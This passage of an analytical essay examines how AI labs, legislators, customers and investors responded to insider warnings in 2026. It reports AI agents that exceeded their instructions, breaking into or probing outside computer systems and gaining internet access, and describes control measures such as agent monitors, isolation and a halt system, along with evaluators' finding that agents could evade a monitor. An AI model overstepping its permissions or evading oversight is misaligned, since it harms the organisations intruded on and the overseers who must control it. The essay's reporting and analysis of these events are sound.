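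The government's best-known answer came on September 8, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ruled out a pause because China wouldn't join one. "If they were to pull ahead of us on AI, then nothing else matters," he said, according to Axios. The July signatories hadn't demanded a pause, and the tools they wanted are meant partly to address Bessent's concern, since a country that can verify its rival is slowing down has less reason to fear slowing down itself.

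The same government had already slowed the labs down more than any staff letter had. Nolan reports that Anthropic suspended two models entirely for several weeks in 2026 to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6.

### Testimony in New York

Some former insiders took their warnings to the New York City Council instead, which was considering a package of AI bills. Kokotajlo, Turner and Jacob Coxon testified on October 5. Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic the month before, volunteered to testify, while the council subpoenaed the other two, which it rarely does. It was the first hearing of all 51 members since 2022.

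Coxon said that humanity was more likely than not to lose control of AI, and Turner put the chance of an AI takeover at "roughly one in three". Legislators can't do much with these estimates, but the witnesses also described how the labs work. Coxon said that AI now writes most of the code at these companies, "and people do not check it that carefully anymore." We would expect checks to loosen like this if labs were normalizing a danger, though this is the impression of one person who had already left.

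Kokotajlo testified that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July had "reasonable-looking scores on their alignment evaluations". If so, a model could pass its lab's own tests and still be dangerous. A legislator can respond by requiring outside tests, or by asking how long a company took to notice a problem, which according to Kokotajlo was days in OpenAI's case.

A city council has little authority over how a company in California trains its models, and the witnesses had left the labs they criticized. The hearing is therefore better evidence of how legislators respond to warnings than of how labs do.

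### The pauses

In July and September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was developing had gone beyond their instructions and entered or probed other organizations' computer systems without permission. Most of the year's slowdowns followed one of those disclosures.

| When | What the lab did | The reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| August 7 | OpenAI slowed work on Astra, its next major model | It couldn't rule out that Astra had "critical" cyberattack abilities |
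| Announced August 18 | OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold | The July incident and the finding about Astra |
| September 20 to October 1 | OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models | A research model had gained limited internet access |
| September 28 | OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Its researchers had raised security concerns |
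| November to January | Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks | It wanted stronger security and alignment first |

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task. Pretraining is the earlier stage, in which the model learns to predict huge amounts of text.

The August slowdown may have been the first public case of a frontier lab holding back a model specifically because of cyber concerns, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). But OpenAI says in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that its own Preparedness Framework required the slowdown. The framework, a policy from 2023, lists dangerous capabilities and the safeguards each one requires.

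Besides a delay, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes stricter isolation for programs that run code written by a model, and a new monitoring system that adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. If the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish conclusively within 30 minutes that it's a false alarm. This rule puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue, whereas before the *Challenger* launch Thiokol's engineers had to prove that the motor would fail.

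On August 28, ten days after announcing that its largest run was on hold, OpenAI began training a model stronger than Astra. It released Astra on September 3, less than four weeks after first warning about it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirms that Astra was the first model to reach the critical threshold, and says the company spent the delay strengthening and testing its protections. The rule of slowing development until safeguards are ready worked roughly as promised, but OpenAI set the threshold, built the safeguards and judged them good enough itself.

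The September pause was the second in three months, KQED reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, so the August measures hadn't prevented another failure. On September 28, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, a full argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, like those in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called this an "aspirational north star", which leaves the company a lot of room to fall short of it.

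*Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November, contains firmer commitments. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and OpenAI's strongest models continually test the barriers around it. A central system can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. A model must pass one review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

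### When OpenAI's researchers objected

The delay of GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a lab doing what its staff wanted. Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that OpenAI attributed the delay to its own researchers' concerns. The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, which is useful but becomes a problem when it persists in something nobody authorized. Saachi Jain, who leads safety systems at OpenAI, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar."

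These researchers had advantages that Boeing's engineers lacked. Judging the model was part of their job, they objected to one release rather than to the whole business, and OpenAI could address their objection by delaying the release. The release would also have come during the company's own training pause, when another failure would have been especially embarrassing. The announcement came the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, which gave OpenAI another reason to look careful.

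OpenAI changed its lobbying that month as well. On September 6 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. Three days later, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, called for mandatory national safety requirements and endorsed four California bills. He wrote that OpenAI hadn't previously endorsed some of the bills and had reconsidered because of the recent jump in capabilities. He cited Pachocki's essay, Astra's abilities and early evidence that AI was speeding up research as reasons for faster policy.

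Companies rarely cite an insider's warning as a reason for changing their position. But Pachocki is one of the most senior people at OpenAI, and an engineer several levels down couldn't count on the same response. Endorsing the bills was also easy, since the legislature had already passed them.

Critics doubted that the lobbying had changed. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accused tech companies of saying one thing while paying lobbyists to do the opposite, and pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in states including Massachusetts. Lehane's post lists the audits in the Massachusetts bill among the measures OpenAI had supported. Both accounts could be true if OpenAI supported a weaker version of the audits than the one Bores had in mind.

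### Anthropic's delay

Amodei published an essay in September calling for a slowdown in AI development, and a sequel on November 30 describing Anthropic's own measures. The company had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes in full the passage where Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading US labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead of a rival, the delay would use up half its lead.

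Anthropic was also moving more than 100 staff to safety work, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. It promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve later ones. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, notes that Amodei had previously called for 60 days. We'd expect the shorter wait from a company that wants a rule for everyone but doesn't want to be the only one following it.

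None of this stops the work that Coxon objected to. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the risk of disaster from building AI depends heavily on how developers go about it, and isn't fixed like the odds of a dice roll. Someone who believes this will naturally answer a warning with better security and more safety researchers rather than by stopping. Coxon thought that Anthropic shouldn't be racing at all, so a six-week delay doesn't meet that objection.

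### A limit that everyone would share

On the same day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that developers would need safeguards in place before each increase in AI's abilities, and that the limits could rise as confidence in the safeguards grew.

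*OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that Altman discussed with staff a voluntary safety pause with rival labs at a company-wide meeting in September, after resignations and public warnings by former researchers.

A shared limit needs something to measure. Pachocki had suggested perplexity a week earlier, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. It describes how well a model predicts text:

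perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each word (strictly, each word fragment) that actually came next. If p is always 1 in 10, the perplexity is 10, as if the model were choosing among ten equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit would forbid labs to go below a set value.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on December 4 that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. A limit on perplexity would also push labs toward more reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at hacking or research without improving its predictions of ordinary text. This problem seems serious because OpenAI's August safeguards were largely about reinforcement learning. Still, Kaplan published Anthropic's figures and offered to work on the idea, so the two companies were at least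 discussing the same mechanism.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* contains the proposal but also calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". The proposal restricts nobody until other labs agree to it, but it meets Schulman's request that labs begin designing ways to slow down without waiting for the government.

### Three dismissals

On October 1, the day OpenAI's second pause ended, The Wall Street Journal reported that the company had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. They disputed the reasons for their dismissal in an open letter on October 8, and OpenAI replied the next day (dates from Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct*, 2026).

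OpenAI said an investigation had found "they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out." The company didn't say publicly what the information was.

The fired researchers give a different account of their dismissal. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that Korbak was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, the evaluator OpenAI had brought in to investigate the July incident. Korbak said talking to METR was his job. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable and, according to the letter, removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

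Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher can break a confidentiality rule while trying to make a model safer, and a company can enforce the rule more strictly against people it finds inconvenient. To tell which happened, we'd need to know what the three shared and how OpenAI treated employees who shared similar material for commercial reasons.

The effect on their colleagues is the same whoever is right. The three wrote that the company's communications had made former colleagues afraid to speak and work as they had before. Employees who can't tell which conversations with outside evaluators could get them fired will probably have fewer of them. OpenAI could reduce the damage by stating exactly what staff may share, which would also protect its secrets.

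### Letting outsiders in

The researchers' letter also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to allow outside safety monitors inside the company. In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They can publish independently, though OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask for delays. OpenAI had made the promise before it fired the three, so their letter can't be the original reason for the promise, though it may have made the promise harder to break.

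Anthropic had acted first, announcing on October 15 that six METR staff had access much like an employee's. It compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to their reports but can't veto them.

A week later, METR reported that it had used this kind of access to find several ways for an agent to avoid the system OpenAI had been using in July to monitor its internal agents. One of its researchers and one from Redwood Research, another safety organization, had spent three weeks testing the system. An employee who found the same gaps might have hesitated to publish them. Evaluators don't depend on the lab for their salaries, although they do need it to keep giving them access.

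### Warnings or incidents?

The timing of the pauses does little to show that staff warnings caused them, because insiders warned the public so often in 2026 that almost any pause would have come soon after a warning. If prominent warnings arrived at random, once every two weeks on average, a pause on a randomly chosen date would have an 86% chance of coming within four weeks after one.

Incidents are rarer, so their timing is better evidence. OpenAI's August and September pauses both came within four weeks after a serious incident. If a year has two such incidents at least four weeks apart, a random date has about a 15% chance of falling within four weeks after one of them, and two random dates would both do so about 2% of the time.

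After agents got out of their test environments, OpenAI isolated its test environments, cut off internet access and monitored its agents more closely. These changes addressed what had just failed. Staff had instead been asking for a way for the whole industry to slow down, and OpenAI proposed its version of that only at the end of November. In its August statement, the company gave the July incident and the Astra finding as its reasons and didn't mention the letter that more than a thousand lab employees had signed three weeks earlier.

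When OpenAI first slowed Astra, it said the model hadn't taken part in the Hugging Face break-in. So one of the slowdowns came from a test result and a written rule, and would probably have happened without any incident. People worried about this kind of model had helped write such rules years before. A warning can therefore take effect years later, after it has become policy.

Warnings may also determine how a company interprets an incident. NASA's managers saw burned O-rings on shuttles that had come home safely and concluded that the design could tolerate the damage. OpenAI, by contrast, treated the July intrusion as a reason to stop and accept "great cost and delays", even though Hugging Face had contained it on its own. A company whose chief scientist and safety teams already expect trouble is more likely to see such an incident as a near disaster.

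The labs may also have had financial and political reasons to pause. In September, OpenAI was so short of computing power that it temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. The shortage doesn't explain the pauses, but a company that needs computing power can use idle training chips for something else. Both leading labs were also asking Congress for rules that would bind their competitors, and a lab can make that request more convincingly if it has slowed down itself.

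Anthropic's delay is the hardest to attribute to an incident. Amodei wrote that it was "not due to any safety or security incidents" and that the company acted proactively. It came after Coxon resigned and two of Anthropic's safety leaders publicly supported much of what Coxon said. But Amodei had signed *Pacing the Frontier* before any of that, and OpenAI's troubles could have alarmed Anthropic even if nothing had gone wrong in its own systems. Records of when Anthropic first discussed the delay, and who proposed it, would be better evidence of its cause than the order of public events. It would also help to know how often staff at either lab asked for a delay and were refused, because companies seldom announce that they decided against delaying a model.

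## Do customers buy less AI when insiders warn?

A lab that won't slow down when its staff warn of danger might do so if the warnings reduce its sales. Buyers had several reasons for concern between July and October 2026, including the Hugging Face break-in, *Pacing the Frontier*, Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic and the hearing in New York. If these deterred buyers, purchases should have fallen or grown more slowly soon afterward.

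### Purchases before and after

The Census Bureau's biweekly survey and Ramp's monthly index both measure American businesses' use of AI often enough to check whether it falls after insiders warn. The Census figures below come from Kent Applied. The others come from Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* and *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*, and from a November letter by Ramp's lead economist, Kharazian, titled *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026).

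| Share of businesses | June or early July | August | September | October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using AI (Census) | 21.5% | 23.2% | 23.8% | 24.6% |
| Paying Anthropic (Ramp) | 42.4% | 43.8% | about 43.7% | 44.8% |
| Paying OpenAI (Ramp) | 39.5% | 39.8% | about 40.6% | 40.6% |

AI use grew faster after the warnings than before. According to Willison, each business gets the Census survey only once every twelve weeks, so surveys twelve weeks apart should reach mostly the same businesses. In one such group, 18.9% used AI in late January, 19.8% in April, 21.5% in early July and 24.6% in early October.

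More businesses also used AI than had expected to. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between December and May, 20% to 23% of businesses expected to be using AI within six months. By November 1, 25% were using it, although the Bureau had changed the question by then. These expectations are a useful baseline because they predate the warnings.

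The warnings might even have worked as advertising. Critics call this "doom marketing", according to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026). That could explain the Census figures, but so could better models and lower prices.

September is the one month in Ramp's figures that looks like a reaction to insiders' warnings. Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger put the risk of extinction above 10%, and Anthropic's share fell by about 0.1 points while OpenAI's rose by about 0.8. However, Coxon had criticized both companies, and OpenAI disclosed more unauthorized intrusions by its agents that month. OpenAI had also just released Astra, which gave customers a reason unrelated to the warnings to prefer OpenAI. Anthropic then gained 1.1 points in October. Its September drop amounts to only about 85 of the roughly 85,000 businesses in the index, and Ramp sometimes revises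 its data.

The number of customers is a poor guide to the labs' income, because a few businesses do most of the spending. According to Kharazian, 1% of businesses provide 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic get from companies in Ramp's data. If a warning drove away a tenth of the other customers, the two labs would lose only about 2% of that revenue.

The biggest spenders cut back in August, after the July warnings. The median company in the top 1% spent $7,205 per employee on AI that month, down 9.7% from July. Ramp offers several explanations: engineers take vacations in August, the labs had cut their prices, and companies were switching to cheaper models. In early November, SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026) still reported that the heaviest spenders had peaked in July. A week later, Kharazian reported that total AI spending had reached a new high in October,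 and that the top 1% had spent 9% more than in September.

Frontier models' share of spending rose from 67.7% in September to 69.5% in October. If fear had caused the cuts, we might expect buyers to avoid these models, because they are the most capable and insiders worry about them most. Some companies had made cheaper models the default for their staff, but they told Ramp that these models performed well and cost less.

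### What happened to the labs' revenue?

Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter, to $16.8 billion, which was slow by its standards. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) attributes the slow growth to several unpopular Claude models, customers' objections to how long Anthropic keeps data from its Fable model, competition from Astra and possibly a summer lull. He takes the risk of extinction very seriously, but doesn't list insiders' warnings among the causes.

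OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). Annualized revenue is usually a recent month's revenue multiplied by 12, so OpenAI was taking in a little over $4 billion a month. The company said it was "rapidly growing".

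The stall began right after a month of resignations, intrusions and a training pause, but the share of Ramp's businesses paying OpenAI didn't fall in October, and their spending on its tokens, the word fragments that labs charge for, rose by 2.1%. OpenAI may also have had less to sell. It was short of computing power in September, and it delayed GPT-6.1 Astra because its own researchers objected. If that delay cost it revenue, the researchers' warning reduced sales by holding back the product, not by frightening customers.

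### Why the figures can't isolate a warning

Prices fell throughout this period. Ramp calculates that businesses paid an average of $1.15 per million tokens in March and $0.68 by the time of its letter on August's spending, a drop of 41%. At the lower price, a company would have had to use about 69% more tokens to spend the same amount. In the November letter, Kharazian reported that prices had fallen a further 21% in a month while spending rose slightly, which suggests that businesses were using over a quarter more tokens. Flat spending can therefore hide a large increase in use. Similarly, the effect of a new model could hide a drop in use caused by a warning.

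Competition was changing too. The share of businesses on Ramp paying SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, rose from about 4.1% to 6.3% in October.

Companies had also started to worry about their AI bills before the July warnings. In June, Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) cited a consultant who said one client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a month. Matt Rogers, the chief executive of Mill, called the risk of customers switching to cheaper models "existential". If a finance chief read that article and cut the AI budget in August, the cut would look like a response to *Pacing the Frontier* in the data.

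We can rule out a mass departure of customers, but not a small effect. A warning that deterred 400 of Ramp's businesses would lower a lab's share by about half a percentage point, which is well within its normal monthly variation.

### Investors bought the warnings too

Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026. According to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), it sold 980 million shares at $83 each, for about $81 billion, and the price rose 17% on the first day. The shares fell below $83 within a week, but by December 4 they were about 45% above that price.

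Anthropic's prospectus for investors contained 69,800 words on risk, compared with 15,600 in Meta's (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company acknowledged concern about existential risk "within our organization". The company also warned that its models write much of its code and do some of its safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine that work. It said the whole insurance industry might not have the capacity to cover a catastrophe.

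These warnings were much less prominent than the word count suggests. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and tried to sound like a normal company. In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) objects that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else.

Even an investor who fully believed the warnings about extinction could reasonably buy Anthropic's shares. Suppose there's a 10% chance that AI kills everyone in the next decade. If that happened, the shares would be worthless, but so would government bonds, gold and shares in a supermarket, so the risk gives the investor no reason to prefer those. They might save less and spend more now, but that would affect all investments.

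The share price depends on future sales, so the successful offering suggests that investors didn't expect the warnings to drive many customers away. Anthropic itself warned that a more ordinary problem, its dispute with the Pentagon, could lead customers to delay or forgo purchases.

### Why one buyer can ignore a catastrophe

Suppose a company pays OpenAI $1 million a year, and there's a 10% chance that OpenAI's work kills everyone. The contract is 1/50,000 of OpenAI's revenue. If canceling it reduced the danger in proportion, which is a very generous assumption, the chance of catastrophe would fall by two in a million.

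Canceling would save, on average, 0.002 lives among the company's own staff and 16,000 among all 8 billion people. The company would bear the whole loss from canceling while its employees got one eight-millionth of the benefit, and few managers would give up a useful product for so little.

The real reduction would be much smaller, because a lab can replace lost sales with investors' money. Anthropic alone had $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz. The company would probably also take its $1 million to another lab. Insiders have warned about frontier AI in general, and a buyer who switches from OpenAI to Anthropic, or from both to SpaceXAI, still helps fund the race between the labs.

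Spending is so concentrated that the 850 or so biggest spenders in Ramp's data would have leverage if they acted together. But most are venture-backed technology, finance and technical services companies, which probably depend on AI more than almost anyone else.

### When the danger has a brand name

Warnings about medicines often concern one product, and the danger is to the person taking it. *Impact of FDA Drug Risk Communications on Health Care Utilization and Health Behaviors* (Dusetzina, Higashi, Dorsey and colleagues, 2012) reviewed 49 studies of what happened after the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned about a drug's safety. Use tended to fall particularly sharply after warnings about a specific drug. Repeated warnings had larger but slower effects, and they put off new users more than existing ones.

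Many of the FDA's warnings had a delayed effect or none. When the agency advised doctors to monitor patients more closely, the extra monitoring was modest and didn't last. Advice about one group of patients often reduced prescriptions for patients outside that group as well.

Safety warnings reduced sales of rosiglitazone, a diabetes drug sold as Avandia. In May 2007, Steven Nissen and Kathy Wolski published an analysis of 42 trials in which patients taking it had 43% higher odds of a heart attack. The FDA issued a safety alert the same day and later added stronger warnings to the label. Worldwide sales fell from about $3 billion in 2006 to about $1.2 billion in 2009. Doctors could instead prescribe pioglitazone, a drug in the same class that the heart attack finding didn't cover.

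The warning may also have been wrong. In 2013 the FDA lifted its main restrictions on rosiglitazone after a new review of a large trial found no higher risk of heart attack than with standard diabetes drugs. So a steep fall in sales shows that buyers believed a warning and could easily act on it, but it doesn't show that the danger was real.

If AI warnings worked the same way, they would mostly reduce the number of new customers. Ramp reported in its letter on August's figures that new adoption was slowing. But more than half of its businesses already paid for AI, so fewer were left to sign up, and growth picked up again in October.

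### Where AI buyers held back

In December 2025 the research firm Gartner published *Cybersecurity Must Block AI Browsers for Now*, which advised companies to block web browsers with a built-in AI agent, such as Perplexity's Comet and OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas. These browsers can send the contents of a confidential page to the vendor's servers, and a malicious website can trick the agent into doing something harmful. A company that followed the advice gave up little, because its staff already had ordinary browsers. The advice shows what a cautious buyer might do, but not how many companies followed it.

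AvePoint, which sells software for managing and protecting company data, found in a 2026 survey that security concerns had delayed AI projects by nearly six months. Like SailPoint, it benefits when customers worry about security. If the figure is roughly right, these buyers were responding to a danger to themselves. But they only postponed AI, so most would still count as adopters within a year.

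The two largest US school districts went further in September 2026. New York City banned student use of generative AI in elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students, according to Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* (2026). The bans came in the same month as the warnings about extinction, but schools had more immediate worries, such as whether children still learn if AI does their homework. Schools could also give up generative AI easily, because teachers had managed without it until a few years earlier and a district can decide for all its schools at once.

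### Named suppliers that buyers kept

Customers don't always buy less when a warning names the supplier and an alternative is available. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese lab. Agents built on one of them were, on average, 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on American frontier models. That is a danger to buyers, who can avoid it by choosing an American model.

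Use of Chinese models has grown anyway. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) describes a November report by the Republican chairs of two House committees. The report names Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor among users. Companies like these models because they are cheap, effective and easy to customize. The chairs called the trend a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years.

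This market still looks small in Ramp's data, which counts companies that pay for platforms offering many models, including Chinese ones. Those companies made up 4.5% of AI-spending businesses in January, 5.8% in June and 6.4% in August. Some of them may use only American models, while companies that run a Chinese model on their own servers may not appear in the data. In June, 96.4% of the companies on these platforms also used OpenAI or Anthropic, so most were adding a cheaper option rather than replacing an American lab.

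A company that runs a downloaded model on its own servers can also keep its data away from the Chinese developer, which removes one of the most obvious dangers to the buyer. Much of what worries Congress, such as American dependence on Chinese technology, would harm people other than the buyer.

The government's action against Anthropic also had little effect on private buyers. In February 2026, President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. Two months later, Anthropic passed OpenAI in business customers for the first time, according to Ramp data reported by Axios. Businesses could easily have bought other AI models, but the dispute was about what the military could do with Claude, so a software company had no reason to think its own use had become more dangerous.

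### What has moved buyers

Buyers have held back most clearly when the danger was to themselves or to people they answer for, and when they could easily do without the product. Buyers kept using Chinese models despite a warning about their own security, which shows how much the ease of doing without a product matters. Holding back is also easier when someone has the authority to decide for everyone, as a school district does. The insider warnings of 2026 met none of these conditions. They were about a danger to all of humanity from a technology that every frontier lab was building, and no customer could reduce that danger much by canceling a contract.

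The evidence for this pattern is fairly good for medicines, where researchers have followed prescriptions before and after dozens of warnings. The evidence for AI is thin. It consists of one vendor's survey, one research firm's advice and the decisions of two school districts. None of these measured purchases before and after a warning, and all of the warnings came from outside the labs. A better test would be an insider's warning that one lab's agent leaks customers' files while its rivals' agents don't. If customers stayed with that lab even then, the reason would be the messenger or the cost of switching, and not just the size of the catastrophe.
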